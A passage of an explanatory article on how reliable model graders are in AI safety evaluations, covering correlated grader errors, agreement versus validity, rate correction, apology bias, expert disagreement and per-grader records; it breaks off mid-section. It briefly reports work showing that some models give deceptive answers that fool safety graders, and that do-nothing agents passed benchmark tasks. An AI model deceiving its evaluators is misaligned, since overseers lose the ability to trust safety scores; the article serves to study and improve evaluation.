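Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ran a similar test on safety data. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had to pick the preferred response in each of 300 pairs from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. On average the three were right 71% of the time. If their errors had been unrelated, a majority vote would have been right about 80% of the time, but it was right only 68% of the time. The drop from 71% to 68% is about nine pairs and could be chance. The gap between 68% and the expected 80% is less likely to be chance, and the correlation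 of 0.60 between the graders' errors helps explain it.

Choosing graders from different companies may not solve this. On a general test of response quality, Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find more shared errors among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models. An evaluator who puts the three best available models on a panel may therefore be choosing graders that make many of the same errors.

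Mixing strong and weak models seems to work better. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open-weight ones, the majority was right on 71.3% of the safety pairs, against an average of 67% for the individual graders. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models were worth about two votes on language tasks. It also tested panels of the five or seven most accurate models, on those tasks and on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Replacing one or two members with less accurate models raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, because the strong models had mostly duplicated each other. The gain is small, and finding the right replacements requires reference labels.

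Shared errors also affect confidence intervals. Ten graders who each judge 100 pairs of responses produce 1,000 verdicts, but these should not be treated as 1,000 separate observations. Hossain and colleagues tested many samples of 100 pairs for a difference between the two sets of responses. The difference was statistically significant in 79% of samples when they treated each verdict as a separate observation, and in 52% when they treated each pair as one observation. The interval around a safety score should therefore reflect the number of responses, however many graders judged each one.

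### When graders disagree about what counts as safe

Graders can also disagree because they apply different standards, and voting doesn't resolve that. The study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues shows how this differs from random inconsistency. Six model graders judged a chatbot's answers in English and five translations. Besides the 300 answers to requests for advice or automated decisions in regulated areas, they judged 56 answers to requests about violence, self-harm, crime and similar topics. The graders answered six yes-or-no questions about each response: whether it was a refusal, was safe, was helpful, explained itself, gave warnings and was culturally sensitive.

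The table gives alpha for the safety question, with percent agreement in brackets. The first six rows show how consistent each grader was with itself across the six languages, and the last row shows how well the graders agreed with one another in English.

| | Regulated advice | Violence and similar harms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 (87%) | 0.80 (95%) |
| GPT-4o-Mini | undefined (100%) | 0.50 (85%) |
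| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.58 (80%) | 0.76 (94%) |
| Command-A | 0.09 (99%) | 0.37 (95%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 (98%) | 0.79 (97%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.29 (99%) | 0.75 (95%) |
| Between the six graders | −0.04 (74%) | 0.60 (92%) |

On advice, Haiku and Llama were each moderately consistent with themselves, but the panel agreed no better than chance. Random mistakes would have made each grader inconsistent with itself as well. The graders more likely applied different standards for safe advice, as Haiku's objection to language models giving such advice at all suggests. A majority vote would then reflect the most common standard on the panel. On violence, the graders' standards were closer, so a vote would be more informative.

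Percent agreement was often high while alpha was low, and not only on safety. The six graders matched 90% of the time on whether the English advice was helpful, but alpha was 0.19. Graders agreed most on things visible in the text. On requests about violence, alpha was 0.90 for whether the model had refused and 0.03 for whether it had been culturally sensitive.

The team also had GPT-4o-Mini reword each advice response in ten ways. Gemini's consistency on safety fell to an alpha of 0.34, with 78% agreement. Some of that inconsistency may be reasonable, because the rewordings included more enthusiastic and more cautious versions, and more confident financial advice could actually be less safe. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which grader was right in any of these cases.

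Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, had the same problem with seven existing safety graders. Some measured how far a response complied with a harmful request, while others checked it against a list of hazards. Fleiss' kappa was 0.23. The team then kept only the responses that every grader called safe or at least five called harmful, which removed 45% of the data and raised kappa to about 0.8. Removing doubtful examples was sensible because they were preparing training data for a classifier. But an evaluator who did the same before publishing a safety score would be reporting high agreement after removing the responses that were hardest to grade.

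A majority vote can also produce a clear-looking result when the graders agree very little. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a paper on making fine-tuned models safer, used the majority verdict of three models for all its main results. The three were unanimous on only about 22% of responses, and each pair agreed on between 36% and 53%. Anyone who thinks agreement makes a score reliable should doubt those results. The paper does at least publish the agreement figures, so readers can see the problem.

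### Model graders and Thai bar examiners

Model graders that agree with one another more than people do are not necessarily more reliable. Akarajaradwong and colleagues investigated why models agree more. Three Thai bar examiners and three leading models graded the same 15 exam answers, using the same question, official rubric and official answer. Alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.77 for the models and 0.36 for the examiners.

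Nearly all of the difference came from one of the three questions. Three candidates reached the right conclusion on it without citing the decisive section of the law, and the rubric had no rule for grading such answers. One examiner considered the reasoning unusable and gave these answers 1 or 2 out of 10. The other two examiners gave them 6 to 8, and the three models gave them 5.5 to 7. On the other two questions, alpha was 0.75 for both panels.

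Strict and lenient grading both fit the rubric, but 22 of the full set of 26 models gave the three disputed answers average scores in or near the range of the two lenient examiners. Three models fell in between, and only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner on average, though it gave one of the answers 5.5. A reader who saw only the models' grades would have had little reason to suspect that a qualified examiner might fail these answers.

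The study used a law exam, not a safety test, and had very few answers (15). The 95% confidence interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71. The examiners also had no practice session to align their standards, and a session would probably have raised their agreement. The study therefore can't show how often model graders overlook a reasonable minority view in safety evaluations. But rubrics for harm have gaps too, and there graders who take the strict reading may catch a dangerous response that others miss.

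*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) also found that, on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, three model graders agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did, but their scores did not match the humans' scores. In Afrasyab's medical test, all four model graders were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians, and a vote among graders can't correct a bias they all share.

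An evaluator can also raise agreement by removing graders who disagree. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues replaced the strict examiner with Claude, the panel's alpha rose from 0.36 to 0.72, although nobody had shown that the examiner was wrong. They suggest looking for gaps in the rubric before choosing graders, and reporting agreement on the affected items separately.

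## The view that graders must be tested against expert judgement

Replacing the strict Thai bar examiner with a model made the panel agree more, but didn't show whether the examiner had been right. People who hold the second view think an evaluator can only find out by testing each grader against reference labels, which are grades, usually from experts, that are treated as correct. Agreement among graders can't replace this test, because graders with the same blind spot will agree on the responses they get wrong.

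Caban cites an extreme case from a study of ten popular tests of AI agents, in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks. Graders applying the same pass rule would all have agreed on those passes. Caban also cautions that a high kappa between a grader and human reference labels shows only that the grader is consistent with those labels, which may contain mistakes.

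The items with reference labels must also resemble the items the grader will grade. Safety graders often do well on clear refusals and clearly harmful answers, but this is little evidence that they can grade half-compliant answers, garbled ones or answers from a new model with a different writing style.

### Correcting an observed rate

Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that a grader flags, and specificity is the share of harmless responses that it leaves unflagged. An evaluator needs both, because a grader that misses most harmful responses can still have high accuracy when such responses are rare.

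The rate that a grader reports is a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives an estimate of the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a grader flags 6% of responses and has a sensitivity of 70%. If its specificity is 97%, the corrected rate is 0.03 / 0.67 = 4.5%. If its specificity is 95%, the corrected rate is 0.01 / 0.65 = 1.5%. The table applies these figures to 1,000 responses.

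| | 97% specificity | 95% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful responses | 45 | 15 |
| Harmful responses flagged | 31 | 11 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 29 | 49 |
| Total flagged | 60 | 60 |

Lowering specificity by two points cuts the corrected rate by two thirds, because there are so many harmless responses that could be flagged by mistake. Sensitivity matters much less here. With specificity at 97%, raising sensitivity from 60% to 80% only lowers the corrected rate from 5.3% to 3.9%. At 94% specificity, false alarms would account for all 60 flags, so the corrected rate would be zero. Below that, the formula gives a negative rate, which usually means the specificity estimate is too low for these responses.

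Measuring specificity this precisely takes many labels. Suppose experts label 200 responses harmless and the grader wrongly flags 6 of them. The estimated specificity is 97%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 93.6% to 98.6%. Even if the evaluator knew the sensitivity exactly, the corrected rate could be between zero and 6.7%.

The experts' time is better spent checking all the flagged responses and a random sample of the rest. In the 97% case, they would confirm about 31 of the 60 flags. If they also read 200 of the 940 unflagged responses, they might find 3 harmful ones, which suggests that the grader missed about 14. The confidence interval for the number missed is 5 to 41, so the true rate of harmful responses would be between 3.6% and 7.2%. That range is still broad, but it excludes a rate of zero and takes only 260 expert labels.

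Evaluators who reuse a grader's old sensitivity and specificity assume that it makes mistakes at the same rates on new responses. A large study of attacks on chatbots suggests that this assumption often fails.

### Responses unlike the ones in the original test

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, examined three changes that could make a safety grader less accurate than its developers reported. The first is a change in the attack (the technique used to provoke harmful output), since some attacks produce strange or garbled text. The second is a change in the model under attack. The third is a change in the type of request, since subtle propaganda may be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

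The researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench and tried five techniques, from simply asking to automated methods, on four open-weight models. People rated 6,642 of the responses on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or above counting as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 of these. Hired labellers, who had passed a ten-question quiz, rated the rest. The researchers checked 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless decisions.

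They then compared four existing safety graders with these labels on 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The classifier built for HarmBench was right on only 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to unmodified requests, and on 58% of Gemma 27B's. Another grader, JailJudge, gives each response a score, but changing the cut-off wouldn't have helped much. Depending on the attack, it scored a harmful Llama response above a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

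These figures understate how well the graders would perform in ordinary use. The labellers saw only responses that another grader, StrongREJECT, had flagged, because labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have used up the budget. This removed most of the easy cases. The labellers also counted partial compliance with heavy caveats as harmful and ignored whether dangerous instructions would work, so a grader would score lower just for defining harm differently.

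StrongREJECT flagged 6,642 responses as harmful, but people judged only 1,437 (22%) of them harmful, so nearly four in five flags were false alarms.

False alarms are a particular problem for attacks that repeat a request with small variations, sometimes up to 10,000 times. Evaluators normally count such an attack as successful if the grader flags any response. A grader with 97% specificity that reads 100 harmless responses has a 95% chance of flagging at least one, if its mistakes are independent. In one comparison, an attack of this kind had the highest success rate of all the methods before correction and the lowest afterwards.

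The researchers corrected the rates by multiplying them by precision, the share of flags that are right. This is simpler than the formula above, but it leaves out harmful responses that the grader missed. In the 97% specificity example, it would give 3.1% when the true rate is 4.5%. Since nobody labelled the unflagged responses, the study can't show how many harmful ones StrongREJECT missed.

The study also tested whether agreement among the four graders indicated accuracy. For several types of request, the graders were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. One grader was right on 54% of all responses but on only 17% of those that the other three all got wrong. The researchers suggest using only the 41 requests that graders handle best. This raises average accuracy to 70% but, like the filtering by Jeon and colleagues, leaves out the hardest cases.

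### Apologies and other surface features

A grader can match the experts for the wrong reason. Chatbots often apologise when they refuse, so a grader that had learned to look for apologies could agree with most of the reference labels. It would misgrade a response that apologises and then gives harmful advice.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 models for this weakness. They paired each response with a copy that opened with an apology, and asked the grader which was safer. The right answer was always a tie, because the two were otherwise identical. The table shows how often some of the graders chose the apologetic copy, minus how often they chose the original.

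| Grader | Net preference for the apology |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 83% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67% |
| Mistral Large | 39% |
| Command R Plus | −2% |
| Command R | −49% |

In a more realistic test, the graders compared responses from two different models, and the researchers added apologies to all the responses from one of them. The effects were much smaller but could still reverse a close comparison. Apologies raised a model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points, and changing which response came first moved it by up to 29 points. Fake citations lowered the win rate by up to 8 points, while longer wording and a friendly offer of further help made almost no difference. A model that apologizes often could therefore get a better safety score without being safer.

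The graders that agreed most with human labels were not necessarily the ones least affected by these tricks, so an evaluator should check both agreement and susceptibility to the tricks. The second check takes little work because it needs no new expert labels. The evaluator can add an apology to some responses, or swap the order of a pair of responses, and see whether the verdicts change.

The graders in this study are models from 2023 and 2024, so the exact percentages may not apply to current ones, but later work found related problems. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Panfilov and colleagues showed in 2025 that some models give deceptive answers that sound harmful and fool safety graders. Yan and colleagues found in the same year that graders react more to malicious language than to real dangerous knowledge, so many attacks graded as successful had produced nonsense. Graders can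 mistake harmless responses for harmful ones, as well as mistaking harmful responses for safe ones when they include an apology.

### Medical graders that were mostly too lenient

Afrasyab's medical test shows what happens when graders' mistakes mostly point in one direction. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and had four models reply to each. A good reply would ask for the missing information, or at least qualify its advice. Afrasyab, a physician, and two independent clinicians then labelled 50 of the 200 replies without knowing which model had written each one or how the model graders had graded it.

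| Grader | Replies judged suitably cautious |
|---|---|
| Stricter clinician | 52% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| More lenient clinician | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |

Compared with the majority view of the three people, GPT-5.5 was too lenient on 16 replies and too strict on 1. Opus was too lenient on 16 and too strict on 3, Gemini was too lenient on 12 and too strict on 3, and Grok was too lenient on 10 and too strict on 4.

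Combining the graders did not reliably make them more valid. Measured against the stricter clinician, Grok alone had a kappa of 0.55. A panel that approved a reply when at least two of the four graders did had a kappa of 0.30. Requiring three approvals raised it to 0.39, and requiring all four raised it to 0.56. This increase makes sense when graders tend to be lenient, because a panel that requires unanimity rejects a reply if even one grader does. Still, the stricter clinician rejected 8 of the 31 replies that all four graders approved.

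With only 50 replies, these differences could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval for Grok alone runs from 0.30 to 0.77 and covers the estimates for all the panels. The study is good evidence that these graders were more lenient than the stricter clinician, but weak evidence about how best to combine them.

### Choosing a rubric and a scale

Reference labels also help an evaluator decide how to instruct a grader. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five methods:

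- **Single rubric:** the grader gets the original rubric in one prompt.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- **List of items:** the grader checks each required element separately, and the evaluator adds up the results.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model splits the rubric into smaller criteria with different weights.
- **Prompt optimisation:** software repeatedly adjusts the prompt to reduce errors on artificial examples.

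The researchers tried these on school essays, two sets of biology tasks and 596 HarmBench responses. Three people had labelled each HarmBench response as harmful or not, which gave it a score from 0 to 3. The table shows the average distance between the model grader's score and the human score, as a percentage of the scale. The researchers did not use the list-of-items method on HarmBench.

| Method | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
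|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 9.8% | 10.5% | 13.3% |
| Criteria decomposition | 23.5% | 19.6% | 38.7% |
| Metaprompting | 43.6% | 52.4% | 43.7% |
| Prompt optimisation | 46.9% | 13.8% | 15.3% |

The simplest method did best with every model, and the more elaborate ones were sometimes more than four times worse. Dev and colleagues suspect that prompt optimisation adapted too closely to the artificial examples. With metaprompting, four of the five models had an average error of either 43.6% or 43.7%. Such similar figures could mean that the rewritten rubric led all four to give nearly every response the same score. If so, the graders would have agreed closely with each other, and only the human labels would have revealed the problem.

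The single rubric was less clearly ahead on the other tasks. On one set of biology questions, the list-of-items method had lower error with the smaller models, although the difference could be due to chance. On the same questions, GPT-4.1 did about as well as three research assistants who had taken at most introductory college biology, and cost less than a thousandth as much. The graders were all older models, and average error doesn't separate false alarms from missed harm, so an evaluator couldn't use these figures to correct a rate of harmful responses. Dev and colleagues advise developers to check their graders against experts in the relevant field before using them.

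The grading scale can also affect how closely model graders match human ones. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had a panel of 12 graduate students and a panel of six models score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The items came from six tests, including one on toxic language and one on moral choices. Each panel was internally very reliable on all three scales, but the two panels' average scores were less consistent with each other. They agreed most on the 0 to 5 scale and least on the 0 to 10 scale.

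The 0 to 10 scale did worse than both a shorter and a longer scale, which is hard to explain, especially as all graders could give fractional scores. The best scale also varied between the six tests, each of which contributed only 25 items. An evaluator would therefore do better to try two or three scales on a labelled sample than to adopt 0 to 5 as a rule.

### When experts disagree

The main objection to testing graders against experts is that experts also disagree and make mistakes. Even a few mistakes in the reference labels can make a good grader look bad.

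Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are harmful and a grader identifies every response correctly. The expert who provides the reference labels catches 45 of the 50 and wrongly marks 19 harmless responses as harmful. The expert is right on 97.6% of responses. But the grader flags only 45 of the 64 responses that the expert labelled harmful, so its sensitivity appears to be 70%. Applying the correction formula changes the grader's correct rate of 5% to 6.4%, the rate the expert would have reported. The formula can only correct a grader's rate towards the experts' rate, which includes the experts' mistakes.

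How much experts disagree depends a lot on the question. *PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to make chatbots' refusals more supportive. For the study, a psychology PhD student and a business-informatics student with no expertise in psychology graded 50 answers on four criteria.

| Criterion | Scale | Kappa between the two people |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the harmful request | Yes or no | 0.85 |
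| Points to outside help | Yes or no | 0.89 |
| Uses a recognisable psychological strategy | 1 to 5 | 0.20 |
| Fits the user's situation | 1 to 5 | 0.29 |

The figures are low partly because plain kappa gives no credit for near misses. Still, they affect how much to trust the study's main result, a 28% improvement in an overall score that averages the four criteria. The finding that the chatbot referred users to outside help in 95% of answers, up from 65%, rests on a criterion that people apply consistently. Its reported improvement in using psychological strategies is much less secure. On that criterion, the model grader also scored answers an average of 0.94 points higher than the psychology student did.

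*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence, because its graders were three certified psychiatrists. They practised with the rubric together for 90 minutes, then independently scored 360 chatbot responses to messages about mental health on eight factors. The intraclass correlation (ICC) ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised it to between 0.22 and 0.56, which is still low.

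The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses on suicide, where the stakes are much higher, than about those on attention-deficit disorder. The ICC was lowest for whether the chatbot was clear about its own limits. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 out of 5 on this factor because the responses did not explicitly say that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for a response to recommend professional help and not present itself as therapy. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that the second gave a 4.

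An ICC can also be low because the responses were all of similar quality, which leaves little real variation to detect. This may explain part of the result, since the psychiatrists' scores typically differed by only about half a point from one another's average. But similar quality can't explain a consistent two-point gap between two psychiatrists reading the same response. If one gave it a 2 and the other a 4, averaging would produce a 3, which neither thought was right.

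Experts in AI safety also disagree. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced researchers to score proposals for safety research and estimated how often different researchers would prefer the same proposal. Agreement was 53% at first, compared with about 50% for guessing. It rose to 68% after the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and the team kept only the researchers' strong preferences. The team then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

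The study shows how to interpret a model grader's score when people disagree, although judging a research proposal is a different task from judging whether a response is harmful. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time. That score should be compared with 77% rather than 100%, because human researchers would not have matched every label either. The 77% applies only to the clearer cases left after filtering, so it is little guide to how anyone would do on the cases the team removed.

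### Clearer criteria, adjudication or a range

Defenders of testing against experts have three main replies to this objection. One is that experts will agree more if the criteria are clearer. *VERA-MH* (2026), a test of how safely chatbots handle conversations about mental health, reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 between practising clinicians who used its rubric. Its developers had narrowed the questions and put them in a fixed order, and they believe this also helped model graders reach an agreement of at least 0.77 with the clinicians.

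The contrast with Jafari's psychiatrists is encouraging, but the two studies used different conversations, rubrics and statistics, so the rubric may not be the whole explanation. A rule stating whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI would at least be easy to write, and it would settle the psychiatrists' biggest disagreement. But evaluators may choose criteria because they are easy to agree on. Two people can reliably tell whether a response contains a helpline number, but a response that includes one can still be cold, confusing or wrong for the person reading it. Caban calls this a problem of content validity, which is whether a test covers everything it is supposed to measure.

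Another response is to adjudicate the disagreement, either through discussion or by asking a further expert. This works well when the disagreement comes from a mistake. Some researchers in *TASTE* had misread a proposal the first time, and a short conversation corrected the misreading.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would have helped their psychiatrists, who had already practised together. Interviews afterwards showed that the psychiatrists understood the rubric but held different views of good care. One put avoiding harm first, one cared most about whether the user would seek help, and one emphasised the user's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues also argue that there may be no correct answer for discussion to uncover, and that experts may just conform to the group if they talk for long enough. If so, the final labels would show high agreement without being any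 more valid. Evaluators who use adjudication should keep the labels from before the discussion, so that others can see how much the experts changed their minds.

The third reply is to report a range. The evaluator calculates the result separately under each expert's standard instead of merging their labels. In Afrasyab's sample, the more lenient clinician judged 30% of replies overconfident and the stricter one 48%. Publishing both figures would give readers a better idea of the uncertainty than an average of 39%.

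Even when experts disagree, the range of their judgements can also show that a grader is wrong, so reference labels can still be useful. GPT-5.5 judged only 16% of the same replies overconfident, well below both clinicians' figures, so it was too lenient by either standard. Grok's 34% was within the range. With only two clinicians and 50 replies, though, the range itself is very uncertain.

A range is less helpful for a yes-or-no decision. If a developer had promised to release a model only when fewer than half its replies were overconfident, the model would pass under both clinicians' standards. If the limit were 40%, the decision would depend on which clinician's standard applied, and the developer should settle that before seeing the results. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their general approach before grading, measuring agreement separately for each criterion, and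 sending the responses with the most disagreement for closer human review.

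## The view that every grader's verdict should be kept

People who hold this view want evaluators to store each grader's verdict on each response, labelled with the grader's name or code, before any voting, averaging or adjudication. Without these records, an evaluator can't measure agreement on each criterion or identify the responses that graders disagreed about most.

In the 200-response example, graders A and B each labelled 12 responses harmful. These totals alone don't show whether the graders agreed, because A and B could have labelled the same 12 responses harmful or two sets with no overlap.

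| Flagged by both | Flagged by only one | Percent agreement | Kappa | Rate if both must flag | Rate if either flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 100% | 1 | 6% | 6% |
| 4 | 16 | 92% | 0.29 | 2% | 10% |
| 0 | 24 | 88% | −0.06 | 0% | 12% |

In the bottom row, A and B never flag the same response and agree slightly less often than chance would predict. The totals are 12 and 12 in every row, so if an evaluator kept only those, nobody could work out how reliable the grading was.

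Storing the number of flags on each response is better, but it doesn't record which grader gave them. In the middle row, 4 responses have two flags, 16 have one and 180 have none. The counts would be the same if A had flagged 4 responses and B had flagged 20. A and B would then have very different standards, and an auditor could only discover this by knowing who gave each verdict.

### What a record should contain

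A sound per-grader record has at least these fields:

| Field | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Item and transcript identifier | Whether every item has a grade, and what the grader read |
| Grader's name or pseudonym | Whether one grader is unusually strict or lenient |
| Model version and settings, for a model grader | Whether the grader changed partway through, and whether a re-run gives the same verdicts |
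| Rubric and prompt version | Whether all the graders applied the same criteria |
| Raw verdict | Whether the software read the grade correctly |
| Reason | Whether a disagreement comes from a misreading or a different standard |
| Time | Whether the grader's standard drifted, or a verdict arrived after the score was known |
| Whether the grader saw other verdicts | Whether the graders reached their agreement independently |
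| Adjudication | Who settled a disagreement, and what the original verdicts were |

Suppose grader A is a language model, and A and B disagree about response 117. A's record might look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item and transcript | Response 117, transcript 117, complete |
| Grader | A |
| Model version and settings | Snapshot of 1 October 2026, temperature 0, single call without tools |
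| Rubric and prompt | Rubric version 3, prompt version 5 |
| Raw verdict | Harmful |
| Reason | Refuses at first, then gives the steps the user asked for |
| Time | 14 October 2026, 10:42 UTC |
| Saw other verdicts | No |
| Adjudication | B's verdict was safe; C decided harmful on 16 October |

If B's reason for "safe" was that the response refuses, an auditor could open the transcript and see that B had missed the second half. If B's reason was that the steps are too vague to help anyone, B was applying a different standard, and the rubric needs a rule about vague instructions. A model grader's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict, so it is better used as a guide to what to check.

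Detailed records can expose serious mistakes in grading. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had nine model graders score chatbot answers three times each to measure their consistency. At first, 99.8% of the repeat gradings were copies of the first one, because software between Anand and the models was returning saved answers. Anand noticed because each record included the identifier of the model's response. Without it, the copies would have looked like consistent grading. Some graders in the same study also returned nothing because the limit on output length was too low, so they were missing from the panel even though the study's design included them. An evaluator should therefore record failed gradings too.

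### A grading platform that keeps its records

One medical school already stores grades in roughly this way. *OASIS* (Shakur, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas has used since 2023 to grade clinical-skills exams with language models. The platform has processed more than 7,000 exam performances, though it grades people rather than AI systems.

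For each run, OASIS saves the list of files it graded, a frozen copy of the rubric, the prompts, the model's name and provider, the model's raw output, the final scores with evidence and reasons, and any decision by a human reviewer. It also saves instructions for repeating the run.

Shakur and colleagues show how OASIS grades a written note on one criterion, clear structure, which is scored from 0 to 2. The model first writes a free-form assessment, and a separate step turns this into a score of 2 with evidence and a reason. OASIS keeps both versions, so an auditor can tell a bad judgement from a mistake in the conversion. The score is "pending" until a reviewer accepts it or overrides it with a comment. After an override, both scores stay in the record.

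OASIS also gives each grading two codes. It calculates the first from the contents of the rubric and the graded file and the identity of the prompt, and the second from the first code, the model and the provider. If two models grade the same note with the same rubric and prompt, their first codes match and their second codes differ. If the first codes differ, the auditor knows that the note, the rubric or the prompt was different.

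The records still have gaps. Reviewers see the model's score and reasons before they decide, and they can accept many scores at once, so an "accepted" score is not an independent human grade, and possibly nobody looked closely at the answer. A provider can also change a model without changing its name, so verdicts from two graders could appear under one label. Shakur and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that even a locally stored model can behave differently under different software.

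### Finding a strict, lenient or drifting grader

An evaluator can find strict or lenient graders by comparing each grader's average with the others' on the same items. Sunkavalli (2026) did this in *LLM Judges as Raters* with 12 models and 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points higher than the human graders, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. Yet the two models' correlations with the human scores were almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.53, because a constant difference in strictness doesn't affect correlation.

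That difference matters a great deal when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed with human graders but failed with the model Nova Lite. Sunkavalli then estimated Nova Lite's average strictness from 100 human-graded essays and corrected for it. That share fell to 10%, but another 16% of the essays now passed with Nova Lite after failing with human graders. This kind of correction fixes the average but not the individual verdicts, and it treats the human scores as correct.

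Graders can also drift over time. With a model grader, the most obvious cause is a new version. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average score shifted in every pair. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points, while moving from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised them by 125. A developer that updated its model grader between two releases could report a change in safety even if the tested models had behaved identically.

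An evaluator can check for this by having both versions grade the same small set of items. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest shift, 19 points, needed about 100 essays. Safety evaluators would probably need more items, or a set chosen to include many borderline cases, because 20 random responses might include no harmful ones.

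Gradual drift in a grader's strictness is harder to see. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that common statistical models of graders assume a grader's strictness does not depend on grading order. Testing that assumption requires a time or sequence number in each record.

Keeping individual verdicts also lets an evaluator recompute the score without one grader. Suppose graders A and B both flag 4 of 200 responses and disagree on 16, and grader C flags 10 of those 16. The majority rate is then (4 + 10) / 200 = 7%. If the evaluator later finds that C used an outdated rubric, they can remove C's verdicts and ask someone else to grade only those 16 responses. If they had kept only the majority labels, they would have to have all 200 graded again.

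### Separating responses, graders and their interaction

An auditor may also want to know how much of the variation in verdicts comes from the responses and how much from the graders. The usual method for this is generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book.

For A and B, count each "harmful" verdict as 1 and each "safe" verdict as 0. The method calculates a mean square for each source of variation, which is a sum of squared differences adjusted for the number of responses and graders. The mean square for responses is 0.0732, and the leftover mean square is 0.0402. Then:

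variance between responses = (0.0732 − 0.0402) / 2 graders = 0.0165

The variance between graders is zero because A and B flagged the same number of responses. The leftover variance is 0.0402, so the responses account for 0.0165 / (0.0165 + 0.0402) = 29% of the total variance. The table compares this with the case in which A flags 4 responses and B flags 20.

| Source of variation | A flags 12, B flags 12 | A flags 4, B flags 20 |
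|---|---|---|
| Responses | 29% | 31% |
| Graders' overall strictness | 0% | 5% |
| Interaction and random error | 71% | 64% |

The interaction is the variation that comes from graders reacting differently to particular responses. It and random error make up most of the variation in both columns. Even the small 5% share in the right-hand column is the difference between a harmful rate of 2% and one of 10%, so an auditor should look at the rates as well as the shares.

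A single verdict from each grader on each response isn't enough to separate the interaction from random error, as Stanford AIMS Lab explains. If A flags response 117 and B doesn't, they may have a lasting difference of opinion, or one of them may have had a bad moment. Having them grade a sample again would show which. Sunkavalli's models scored every essay three times, which made the separation possible:

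| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Essays and essay topics | 60% |
| Graders' overall strictness | 17% |
| Graders reacting differently to particular essays or topics | 15% |
| Differences between repeat runs | 8% |

Running the same grader many times and averaging the results would reduce only the last 8%.

The theory also helps an evaluator decide whether to pay for more items or more graders. When the aim is to compare several tested models, the formulas are:

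error = model-by-item variance / items + model-by-grader variance / graders + leftover variance / (items × graders)

reliability = variance between models / (variance between models + error)

The model-by-grader variance is large when some graders favour particular models. Suppose the variances are 1 between models, 10 for model-by-item, 0.5 for model-by-grader and 20 for the residual. One grader and 100 items give a reliability of 0.56. Using 1,000 items raises it only to 0.65, because extra items don't reduce the effect of the grader's favouritism. Three graders on the original 100 items give 0.75, with 300 verdicts per model instead of 1,000.

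Anand found this limit in real data. On MT-Bench, a general test of chatbot answers, a single current model grader could not exceed a reliability of 0.798, just short of the usual target of 0.8, however many questions were used. The limit rose to 0.986 when graders chose between two answers instead of scoring each one. But in these comparisons, a model's answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when it was shown first than when it was shown second, so the record also needs to include the order in which the answers were shown.

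### The AI Security Institute's model of grader effects

AISI has developed a statistical model that estimates these effects together. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, assume that each grade reflects a position on a hidden continuous scale:

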